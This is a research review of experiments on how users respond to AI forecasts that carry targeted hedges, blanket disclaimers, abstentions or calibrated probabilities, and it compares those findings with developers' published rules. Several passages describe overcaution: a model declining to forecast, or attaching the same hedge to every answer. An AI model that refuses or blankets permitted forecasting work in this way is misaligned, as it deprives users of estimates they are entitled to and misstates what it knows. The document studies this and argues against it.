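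These results show how people read plain answers in general, but not whether hedging some answers makes people trust the rest more. The evidence for that is weak. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people who saw impersonal hedges on some answers agreed with 85% of the unhedged ones, compared with 81% in the group that never saw a hedge. With first-person hedges, the figure was 80%, so there was no sign of extra trust.

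The puzzle results are also mixed. When hedges were placed according to the model's uncertainty, people accepted 62% of unhedged errors, up from 56%. When the researchers hedged only wrong moves, acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%. In both cases, unhedged errors sounded less confident to people who saw hedges on other moves than to people who saw no hedges, perhaps because doubt about one move carried over to the next.

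People probably trust unhedged answers to begin with, and hedging other answers may not increase that trust by much. A bad forecast given without a hedge can still mislead users badly, because most of them will act on it.

### A few misleading hedges

Zhou and colleagues also studied what happens as people get used to an AI's wording. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds of the capitals game and saw the result after each round. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking up the answer. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

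One group of participants played a game with an AI that expressed certainty when it was right and uncertainty when it was wrong. They made the best choice 97% of the time, and after about 20 rounds they followed its wording almost perfectly. The researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

For two other groups, the AI's wording was misleading on five of the first 20 questions and accurate on the remaining 30.

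| What the AI did wrong | Best choice, first 20 rounds | Best choice, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded certain about five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Sounded uncertain about five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges hurt people's performance more at first than confident mistakes did, but people recovered fully once the hedges stopped. After confident mistakes, people were still doing worse 30 questions later. They also relied slightly more often on hedged answers, even though every hedged answer in that version was wrong. The confident mistakes seem to have damaged their trust in the AI's wording as a whole.

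This is a good argument for more hedging when a model is unsure how reliable it is. It may apply especially to forecasts, because even a justified "it will happen" sometimes turns out wrong, and users may count the failure against the model. But about a third of the AI's confident answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. If a model stated forecasts plainly only when they had at least a 95% chance of being right, no more than one in 20 should fail, and the damage would presumably be smaller.

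These players saw the right answer immediately and still needed about 20 rounds to get used to accurate wording. Forecast users would learn more slowly because they have to wait to see what happens.

### Marking uncertain words and steps

A model can also hedge some parts of an answer and not others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared ways of showing an AI's uncertainty to 192 people who used its help to answer difficult medical questions. One group saw nothing about uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading over the words the model was less sure of.

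In one study, shading on the words in an AI's answers showed how likely the model was to produce each word. People who saw the shading agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty information. People who saw the shading may have taken the unshaded words as reliable, although the study did not test this. A model can assign a high probability to a word even when the resulting statement is false.

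The diagram of reasoning steps did not increase agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on the AI's sources for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer and felt less need to check elsewhere. Relying on the diagram this way would be a mistake if the model's percentages were too high, as the researchers say they often are when models are wrong.

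None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The displays also differed in their graphics and in how they estimated uncertainty, so the study can't show that the level of detail caused the changes in behaviour. Still, people were not generally more careful when they saw more detail about where the model was unsure.

### If every answer has the same hedge

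None of these experiments put the same hedge on every answer, so we can only infer how people would react. The loss of information can be calculated, though, and the capitals game shows how large it can be. Someone who followed perfectly accurate wording for 50 rounds would earn 25 points. If every reply began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", a player who knew no capitals could expect to score zero, whether she relied on all the answers, none of them or a random selection.

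A blanket hedge would also mean that users never saw an unhedged answer, so they couldn't take the lack of a hedge as a sign of confidence. This could be useful with a model that often fails to hedge its mistakes, but the model would have to hedge its best forecasts too, which people would be right to act on.

How much harm this did would depend on whether people took the hedge seriously. The puzzle experiment suggests what could happen if they did. The researchers hedged 42 moves because the model was uncertain about them, and they used the same hedge whether a move was right or wrong. Without hedges, people accepted 87% of the right moves in this set and 57% of the wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. With hedges, they accepted 49% and 41%, a gap of 8 points. They could still use the description of the piece to tell right moves from wrong ones, but they seem to have used it less.

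This is only rough evidence about the effects of a blanket hedge, because the set included just 13 right moves and participants also saw moves without hedges. If the pattern held for forecasts, a blanket hedge could lead users to neglect useful details in the forecast, such as the reasons behind it, in addition to hiding how confident the model is.

People may learn to ignore a hedge they see all the time. Rathi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from Japanese, whose speakers traditionally hedge more than English speakers. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to express its confidence, it also hedged more in Japanese, and 59% of the expressions it used in that language were hedges. In a separate test, bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English.

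The researchers think hedges convey less uncertainty in Japanese because they are more common. But the same people relied more on Japanese answers that expressed certainty too, so the difference may not be specific to hedges. The study compared languages with long-established hedging habits, not users adapting to a new rule. If people did learn to ignore a required hedge, the rule would do less harm to good forecasts, but the model would need different words to warn them about a bad one.

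## Forecasting with an AI that gives a number and with one that does not

A cautious developer might obey a hedging rule by having the model give no forecast. "Nobody can know the exchange rate in December" expresses uncertainty and can never turn out wrong. In a few experiments, people have forecast real events with help from an AI that either gives numbers or withholds them. The results give some idea of what users lose when a model refuses to forecast.

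### Three assistants and six questions

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 991 people in November 2023. Participants forecast six numbers for the end of December, including migrant arrivals across the Mediterranean, the number of commercial flights in operation and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. Each person could chat with one of three assistants. They had to send it at least one message, but could otherwise use it as much as they liked.

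- The careful assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models. Its instructions were to start from base rates, weigh the evidence on both sides and give a best estimate, with a range for the likely outcome.
- The biased assistant was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates.
- The control assistant was DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, with the instruction "You do not provide forecasts at all".

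The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the outcome. To compare errors on flight questions with errors on exchange-rate questions, they divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. They also limited the influence of extreme values. Lower scores in the table are better.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error, without the Bitcoin question | Error of the median forecasts, without the Bitcoin question |
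|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Control, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

The careful assistant cut the average error by 24% compared with the control, and the biased one cut it by 28%. The difference between the two assistants was not significant.

The biased assistant compared well with the careful one because of a single question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Some people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The median forecast in the biased assistant's group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two assistants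 is less certain than their advantage over the control.

### Why bad forecasts still helped

The biased assistant's own forecasts were poor. When the researchers asked it directly, its figure for migrant arrivals was almost six times too high and its figure for new AI papers more than four times too high. The careful assistant was closer on all six questions. Surprisingly, people still did better with the biased assistant than with one that gave no forecasts.

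The biased assistant lowered the average error but made the group's median forecasts worse than the control group's (last column of the table). A few wild guesses can raise an average a lot but hardly affect a median, so the assistant probably helped mainly by preventing wild guesses. Someone with no idea how many flights operate in a day could be wrong by a factor of 100. The biased assistant's figure was 46% too high, but still close enough to put that person in the right range. On this question, the average error fell from 0.39 with the control to 0.03 with the biased assistant. On the exchange rate, which anyone can look up, people with the biased assistant did slightly worse than the control group (0.78 against 0.67).

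If this explanation is right, withholding a number does the most harm when users don't know roughly how large the answer should be. The harm could be smaller for yes-or-no questions, where a probability can't be wrong by a factor of 100 in the same way. Schoenegger and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people benefited from discussing the questions with a model that would reason in numbers, but the trial did not separate the two explanations.

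### Why the trial doesn't settle the cost of hedging

The control assistant gave no forecasts, but it was also a weaker model. People using a GPT-4-Turbo that refused to forecast might have done nearly as well, because it could still have told them last December's migrant numbers or explained what a hash rate is. The study also had no group without an AI, so the control assistant could have made people's forecasts worse, although Schoenegger and colleagues think this unlikely.

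No two groups differed only in hedging. The careful assistant had instructions to give a range around each estimate, so it was the one that hedged properly, and its users did best when the Bitcoin question was excluded. The trial is therefore evidence against refusing to forecast, not against hedging. To measure the harm from a hedging rule, researchers would need to give several groups the same model and vary only the form of its answers: a number alone, a number with a disclaimer, a number with a range, or a disclaimer alone.

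The models are also old. Schoenegger and Park found in 2023 that GPT-4 forecast significantly worse than the median of a human crowd, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between a team of the ten best bots and a team of professional forecasters. Users probably lose more when a current model withholds its number than when an older one does.

### A model that asks questions instead of answering

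A more recent pilot study used an assistant designed to withhold its answers. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) used 30 yes-or-no questions that closed between November 2025 and January 2026 on Polymarket, a prediction market. In the main study, 77 people worked in teams of three but forecast individually. Some teams had no AI, and the others could consult one of four language models.

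People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, and those with access to a model did hardly better, averaging about 0.136. The models alone scored 0.055. The scores of people with access depended heavily on how they used the model.

| How people used the model | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted its answer with little further thought | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
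| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |

The people who used the model to check their guesses did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. According to Ming, they used it to confirm their reasoning rather than to challenge it, so even a good forecast evidently didn't help them.

Another 30 people worked with a "Socratic" model, which Ming had retuned to prompt them to reason instead of giving them answers. People who would probably have copied a model's answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Those who reasoned with the model scored 0.042, almost as well as their counterparts in the main study, and they made up 30% of the group, compared with 21% in the main study. But users rated their satisfaction with the model at only about 1 or 2 out of 10.

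Withholding the answer therefore seems to have hurt mainly the people who would have relied on it most. The comparison is rough, though, because the Socratic model was based on the weakest type of model in the study, while some people in the main study had much stronger ones. Ming also sorted people into types after the fact. Teammates discussed the questions before giving their forecasts, so the results contain less independent evidence than if the same number of people had forecast alone.

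### People already discount the number

Even when an AI gives a definite figure, people usually move only partway toward it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a city manager who forecasts municipal tasks. They made a first forecast, saw numerical advice and then made a final forecast. When the advice came from two AI systems, they still gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that most people in an experiment on pension investments moved their choices only partway toward the AI's recommendation, and that their risk-adjusted performance did not detectably improve.

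Shrinking a model's forecast toward 50% can do more harm when users average it with their own estimates. Suppose a user starts at 40% and gives two thirds of the weight to the model's forecast. If the model forecasts 90%, she ends up at 73%. If it shrinks the 90% to 70%, she ends up at 60%. If she should act above 65%, she would act in the first case but not in the second.

It can still be sensible to discount the AI's forecast when the user knows something the model doesn't, but this may be less common than people think. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of forecasts about business ventures, found that combining the best human's forecasts with the best model's was no more accurate than using the model's alone. The study combined the forecasts after they were made, so it doesn't show how accurate the two could have been if they had worked together.

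### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Developers may worry that people will ignore an AI that admits uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies that tested this with human and statistical advisers. In these studies, 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event, then rated it or chose between two advisers.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes research that distinguished advisers who sound unsure from advice that presents an event as uncertain. Some advisers began a prediction with "I am not sure, but I think". Others gave the Chicago Cubs "a 57 percent chance" of winning a baseball game, called them "more likely" to win, or predicted that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points.

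People rated confident advisers more favourably than those who said they were not sure. But they rated advice with a probability, a range or "more likely" at least as highly as a flat prediction, and when they had to choose between advisers, most preferred the one whose advice was uncertain. However, they disliked "probably" from an adviser who otherwise sounded confident.

These results fit the earlier finding that a numerical range barely reduced trust in a statistic, while a sentence about uncertainty reduced it more. They also suggest that a model can be open about uncertainty without putting users off, provided it says how likely the event is and doesn't describe its own doubts. But "I'm not sure" is a useful warning when the model is guessing, because "There is a 57% chance" sounds equally authoritative whether the figure comes from a betting market or is made up.

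People may rate advice highly without acting on it, so Gaertig and Simmons later tested whether they use it. Their paper *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 people. In most of the studies, participants predicted sports results and then saw an adviser's best guess, such as 45 total points in an American football game. Half the participants also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and earned more money for greater accuracy.

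Adding the range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's guess. The effect was small, but it went in the same direction in all but one of the 12 studies. Because the adviser's guesses were usually better than the participants' own, following them more often was generally a good idea.

In the sports studies, however, the range had the same width for every game within a study. In the football studies, it was always 15 points either side of the best guess. The range was therefore a blanket hedge, though it did show how large the errors usually were. A blanket hedge in numbers can evidently make a forecast more persuasive without helping anyone judge which forecasts to trust. In one study, the range was no less persuasive even when the researchers had deliberately moved the best guess 5 to 8 hits away from a sensible baseball forecast. A developer shouldn't take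 users' willingness to follow a hedged forecast as evidence that the hedge is informative.

### When an AI declines to answer

A model could also forecast when it has good evidence and stay silent when it doesn't. This extreme form of targeted hedging could change how users treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment.

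Participants made a choice, read the AI's advice and could then change their minds. One group received advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle of the experiment. The researchers told the second group that the AI would give advice when it judged that its input would help, but they picked the two decisions at random. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and all the AI's advice was sound.

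The table shows how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on those last two decisions. The experts are the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect on experts differed significantly from the effect on everyone else, whose small drop could be due to chance. The AI's silence seems to have kept experts willing to take its advice, rather than making them more willing than they were at the start. When their first choice was wrong, experts in both groups initially took the advice about 60% of the time. Later, that rate fell to 41% among those who always received advice but was 67% among those who had seen the AI decline to give it.

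People's stated confidence in the AI's recommendations did not explain the result, because the effect of declining to answer on that confidence did not differ significantly between experts and others. Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts grow tired of comparing the AI's view with their own. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 points of the increase in acceptance. Experts may also have been annoyed when the AI that always advised recommended an alternative to a choice that was already good, but the researchers found no sign that people who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

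This experiment tested only occasional silence, and on decisions with known good answers rather than on forecasts. The silences were also random, so they could not show users where the model has the least information, which is the main potential benefit of silence. The frost example illustrates the size of that benefit. With calibrated numbers every night, the grower pays an average of 16. If the model stays silent on the 20 nights when the chance of frost is 50%, she can cover her plants on those nights and still pay 16. If it stays silent on 20 nights at random, she pays 16.80. If it gave no forecast on any night, she would pay 20, the same as if it always answered "It may happen".

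## The same warning on every AI answer: developers' rules and the evidence

ChatGPT already displays a standard notice that it "can make mistakes", whatever the model has written. A rule to hedge every forecast would put a similar warning inside the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that have published the most detailed rules for their models, ask for something different.

### What developers ask of their models

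*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic trains its Claude models on, lists calibration as one part of honesty. It calls for Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". A model that puts the chance of frost at 90% falls short of this standard if it tells the grower 70% or 99%.

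In the constitution, Askell and colleagues also reject "hedge-everything" helpfulness and count excessive disclaimers among the things that make Claude annoying and less useful. They call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or to placate people "epistemic cowardice" and consider them a breach of honesty. "Nobody can know the exchange rate in December" comes close to this if the model has a reasonable estimate and withholds it.

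Askell and colleagues also argue that training a model to recommend professional help whenever a user mentions emotions, even when this doesn't help them, might teach it that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. They worry that this trait would then affect its other behaviour. A rule to hedge every forecast could have the same effect, but they present this argument about training as their current understanding and cite no experiment on hedging. They acknowledge that Claude doesn't always behave as the constitution describes.

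OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced a new version organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That means hedging only where the model is uncertain, because a model that expressed the same doubt about everything would misstate what it knows.

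An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also named expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of errors. In a version before that, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are weak defaults that the context can override, and Mowshowitz finds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that this has not changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

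Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable, as *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) explains. The Act doesn't require a hedge on every forecast, and readers can't judge from an AI label how likely a forecast is to come true. Requiring a hedge on every forecast therefore seems to be a proposal that nobody has adopted yet.

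Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that medical disclaimers had become rare in AI models' answers. This decline alone doesn't show whether patients are worse off, because that depends on whether people acted on the disclaimers when they were common.

### The case for a blanket rule

Askell and colleagues prefer good judgment to strict rules. But they acknowledge that people can easily see when a model has broken a clear rule, that the rule doesn't rely on the model's good sense, and that users find it harder to talk the model out of following it. They think rules make most sense when errors would be very serious or when judgment may not be reliable enough.

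Supporters of a blanket hedge can argue that forecasting meets both conditions. Some forecasts guide expensive decisions, and models often misjudge their own reliability. Many users accept fluent text without questioning it, as people did with plain replies in the experiment about capitals. A developer may also hope that a standard warning will protect it in court.

The rule's advantage is that it is simple to check. A program could search ten thousand answers for a hedge in minutes, while a calibration check needs hundreds of forecasts and may take months. But a model that wrote "I could be wrong" after everything would also pass. Someone would still have to define which statements count as forecasts. "Your flight leaves at 9:40" is a statement about the future, but few travellers would want a hedge on it unless there was reason to expect a delay.

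Developers can also test for more than whether an answer contains a particular phrase. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, which covers honesty and factuality as well as simpler matters of style. Such tests can't replace a record of forecasts and outcomes, but they weaken the argument that developers must choose rules they can enforce with a word search.

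The legal argument for putting the same warning on every answer is weaker. US securities law protects a company only if its warning identifies what could make that particular forecast wrong. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity. It held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The case doesn't settle what a warning inside the answer would achieve. Courts have also punished lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from such cases that responsibility depends on how people check an AI's output, not just on whether someone disclosed that it could be wrong.

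The best argument for a blanket hedge is that it covers even the errors a model makes with high confidence. The models tested on KalshiBench made many errors when they were more than 90% confident, and a hedge triggered by low confidence would have missed all of them. A blanket hedge would have appeared on every one, though users would still have had to guess how far to discount the models' forecasts.

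A developer can use a model's past accuracy to estimate how much users should discount its answers, without relying on the model to judge its own reliability. For example, every answer from Qwen3-235B could carry the sentence "This model has been right on about 66% of questions like this". Like "I could be wrong", the sentence would be the same on every answer, but a user could compare the 66% with how sure she needs to be before acting. She would lose little by not seeing the model's confidence in each answer, because its most confident answers were hardly more reliable than the rest. The sentence would mislead her if her question were much harder or easier than those used to calculate the 66%.

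### A fixed disclaimer in a controlled trial

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested how a fixed disclaimer affects people's reliance on an AI. Its 400 participants, all US crowdworkers, each answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They also estimated from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar and how many jellybeans were in another. They answered each question alone, read advice that GPT-4o had written in advance, and then answered again. Good answers earned a small bonus.

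The researchers prepared both right and wrong advice for the logic questions and gave out each about equally often. A control group saw the advice as the model had written it. The other groups saw one of these versions:

- the same advice followed by a fixed sentence, which reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem because the model might lack context
- the same advice with red shading over words to which the model had assigned a low probability
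- the model's reasoning without its final answer, which people had to work out for themselves

Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, since anyone who already agreed with the model had no decision to make. The last column of the table divides the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, so a ratio of 1 would mean people couldn't tell good advice from bad.

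| What people saw on the logic questions | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Advice and fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Advice with shading | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only measure that significantly raised the ratio. This is the best result for a blanket hedge in any of these experiments, and it is surprising because the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong advice. The disclaimer may have prompted people to reread the argument and find the flaw.

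The evidence for the effect is weak, though. The 12-point fall in following bad advice was borderline statistically significant, and the 5-point rise in following good advice could easily be chance. Across both tasks, Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons between a measure and the control group, so one or two results as strong as the 12-point fall could occur by chance. None of the measures significantly changed how many final answers were right.

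### When less reliance helps

The shading and the reasoning without the answer also made people follow bad advice less often, but they seemed to make people follow good advice less often too. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the user. Based on the table, the shading prevents 18 mistakes for every 100 pieces of bad advice and causes 14 for every 100 pieces of good advice, so it helps only if less than about 56% of the advice is good. For reasoning without the answer, the limit is about 70%.

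If a model's advice were good 90% of the time, the shading would prevent about 2 mistakes in every 100 disagreements and cause about 13. This estimate assumes that people would react to a better model in the same way, and the drops in how often people followed good advice were not statistically significant. Still, a measure that seems protective in an experiment where half the advice is wrong could do harm with a much better model.

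The disclaimer also seems to have reduced reliance on advice in general when people estimated the contents of the jars. The advice in this task was a number, so people could move their estimates part of the way toward it. The table uses three definitions of following the advice. Advice counts as good if moving toward it would have improved the person's estimate.

| How far people moved toward the advice | Good advice, no disclaimer | Good advice, disclaimer | Bad advice, no disclaimer | Bad advice, disclaimer |
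|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distance | 91% | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| More than halfway | 80% | 74% | 61% | 53% |
| Almost all the way | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

Only the fall from 32% to 21% was significant. People who saw the disclaimer moved significantly less toward the model's number overall, but they were not significantly better at telling good advice from bad under any of the three definitions, and their estimates were no more accurate.

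Bo and colleagues suggest that the two tasks gave different results partly because the advice about the jars was longer and more detailed. Another possible reason is that people could act on the reminder to verify only in the logic task, where they could reread the argument and test each option. They couldn't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar, and the researchers had asked them not to use outside help. Forecasts are more like the jars in this respect, because nobody can check next month's outcome. But a user can sometimes check the evidence behind a forecast, so a link to tonight's weather data might help her more than a reminder to verify.

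The disclaimer had some other advantages. In the logic task, people across all groups became more confident after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, but among those who saw the disclaimer and followed the advice, confidence rose less when the advice was bad. The disclaimer also added hardly any reading time, whereas people spent much longer on reasoning without an answer. However, people rated advice with any of the three measures as less helpful.

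### Other general warnings

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on how people respond to false information from AI advisers. They found that general warnings were among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but had the weakest and most mixed effects. One trial they describe, by Kıyak and colleagues, tested ChatGPT's own notice on medical students using the model to reach a diagnosis. Students who saw the notice followed the model's advice about as often as those who saw no warning.

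The notice may have had no effect because medical students probably already know that ChatGPT makes mistakes, just as the students who chose between mutual funds knew that returns were not guaranteed. A trial with people who have never used a chatbot could turn out differently. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer did reduce students' reliance on a model's wrong guidance.

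Some warnings change people's attitudes without helping them spot errors. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also describe, telling people about the source made them more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. A developer who measured only scepticism would have concluded that the warning worked.

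Clayton and colleagues found in 2020 that a general warning about misleading news reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Hedging every forecast could have the same effect, though headlines are not forecasts.

More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three kinds of task, the descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately. A forecasting model could carry a similar note, such as "This model often misses news from the past week." Even if the note were the same on every answer, it could help users decide which forecasts to doubt, because they know whether their questions depend on recent news.

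### Getting used to a warning

Participants in Bo and colleagues' trial typically finished in under ten minutes, and the disclaimer group saw the disclaimer four times. Someone who asks a model for ten forecasts a day would see a required hedge about 300 times a month. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may not last, because people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded (alarm fatigue). They expect disclaimers to work best on new users and in products people use only occasionally.

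How quickly people start ignoring the warning probably depends on how often the advice is wrong. Half of the logic advice was wrong, so the disclaimer was justified about half the time. If a model is right on 95% of its forecasts, 19 out of 20 warnings accompany a correct forecast. The road-salting games can't show how quickly people would start ignoring warnings on a model this accurate, because most of the advice to salt was a false alarm.

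Short trials can't show whether people who learn to skip the standard hedge also miss a serious one. Researchers could give people the same model for two months, add a fixed hedge to every forecast for half of them, and measure how often both groups check its answers in the first and last weeks. Near the end, the model could give everyone a few forecasts with a specific warning, such as "The two weather models disagree about tonight." If the people used to the fixed hedge were less attentive to this warning, the rule would be causing harm that a ten-minute experiment could not detect.

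Bo and colleagues' trial may also have made the disclaimer look more or less useful than it would be in daily life. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice, which by itself makes people think harder. Many users go straight to the model's answer. They may rely on it more and so benefit more from a warning, or they may never read the warning.

### Three other rules

A developer who wants to warn users could instead show a notice once per conversation, have the model hedge only when its confidence is low, or have it give a probability with every forecast. To compare these rules on the 100 nights of frost forecasts, suppose again that the model answers only "frost" or "no frost" unless a rule requires more, and that it answers "no frost" on the 20 nights when the chance of frost is 50%. Covering the plants costs the grower 20, and a frost on uncovered plants costs her 100.

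| Rule | What the grower does | Average cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| One notice, which she ignores | Follows the flat answers | 22 |
| A disclaimer on every answer, which makes her distrust them all | Covers the plants every night | 20 |
| A hedge on the 20 nights at 50% | Covers on "frost" and on hedged nights | 16 |
| A hedge on 20 nights at random | Covers on "frost" and on hedged nights | 21.60 |
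| A calibrated probability every night | Covers when the chance is above 20% | 16 |

In this example, the disclaimer on every answer saves the grower 2 a night because covering the plants is cheap and the model is often wrong when it predicts no frost. A grower whose protection costs 80 would be worse off distrusting the model. She pays an average of 46 if she follows its flat answers, and 50 if the disclaimer leads her to ignore them and never protect her plants.

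A notice shown once per conversation changes the forecasts least. The model can still write "no frost" on one night and "probably no frost" on another, and people might take longer to tire of the notice because they see it less often. But they may forget it by the time they reach the forecast that matters, and it won't be included if they copy the forecast into an email. General warnings also have weak effects. The notice would be more useful if it gave the model's measured accuracy or described where the model tends to fail.

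A hedge triggered by low confidence saves the grower as much as a full set of probabilities if it appears on the right nights. Random hedges save her only 0.40 a night compared with no hedge, and she would do better to ignore the model and cover the plants every night. The hedges in the puzzle experiment were not much better than random, so a developer would need to test the trigger before relying on it.

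Even a good trigger for hedging can't suit everyone. The grower is right to leave her plants uncovered when the model answers "no frost" and the chance of frost is 10%. Someone drying raisins should protect them whenever the chance of rain is above 3%, so a plain "no rain" leaves out a 10% chance that this person needs to know about. The developer could have the model hedge every forecast that has more than a 3% chance of being wrong, but then people with higher thresholds would see hedges on many forecasts that they should just act on.

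A calibrated probability with every forecast works for all of these people. It also satisfies a rule that every forecast must express uncertainty, and a program can detect a missing number as easily as a missing disclaimer. Once outcomes are known, the developer can check the numbers against them. A model that wrote "70%" every time would pass the program's check, but its resolution would be zero because its forecasts wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

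Numerical forecasts have problems too. They have to name a definite event, as with the chance of rain, but some questions, such as how a war will change a region, can't be reduced to a single event. Users could also confuse the chance that the answer is "yes" with the chance that the model's answer is right, as several KalshiBench models seem to have done.

A rule that covered every statement about the future would also require too many percentages. A plan for a weekend trip might include a dozen train times and opening hours, along with a forecast of heavy snow on the mountain road. If each had its own percentage, the traveller could overlook the one for snow, which should change her plans. A developer could exempt timetables and similar facts, but on the day of a rail strike the train times might be the least certain part of the plan.
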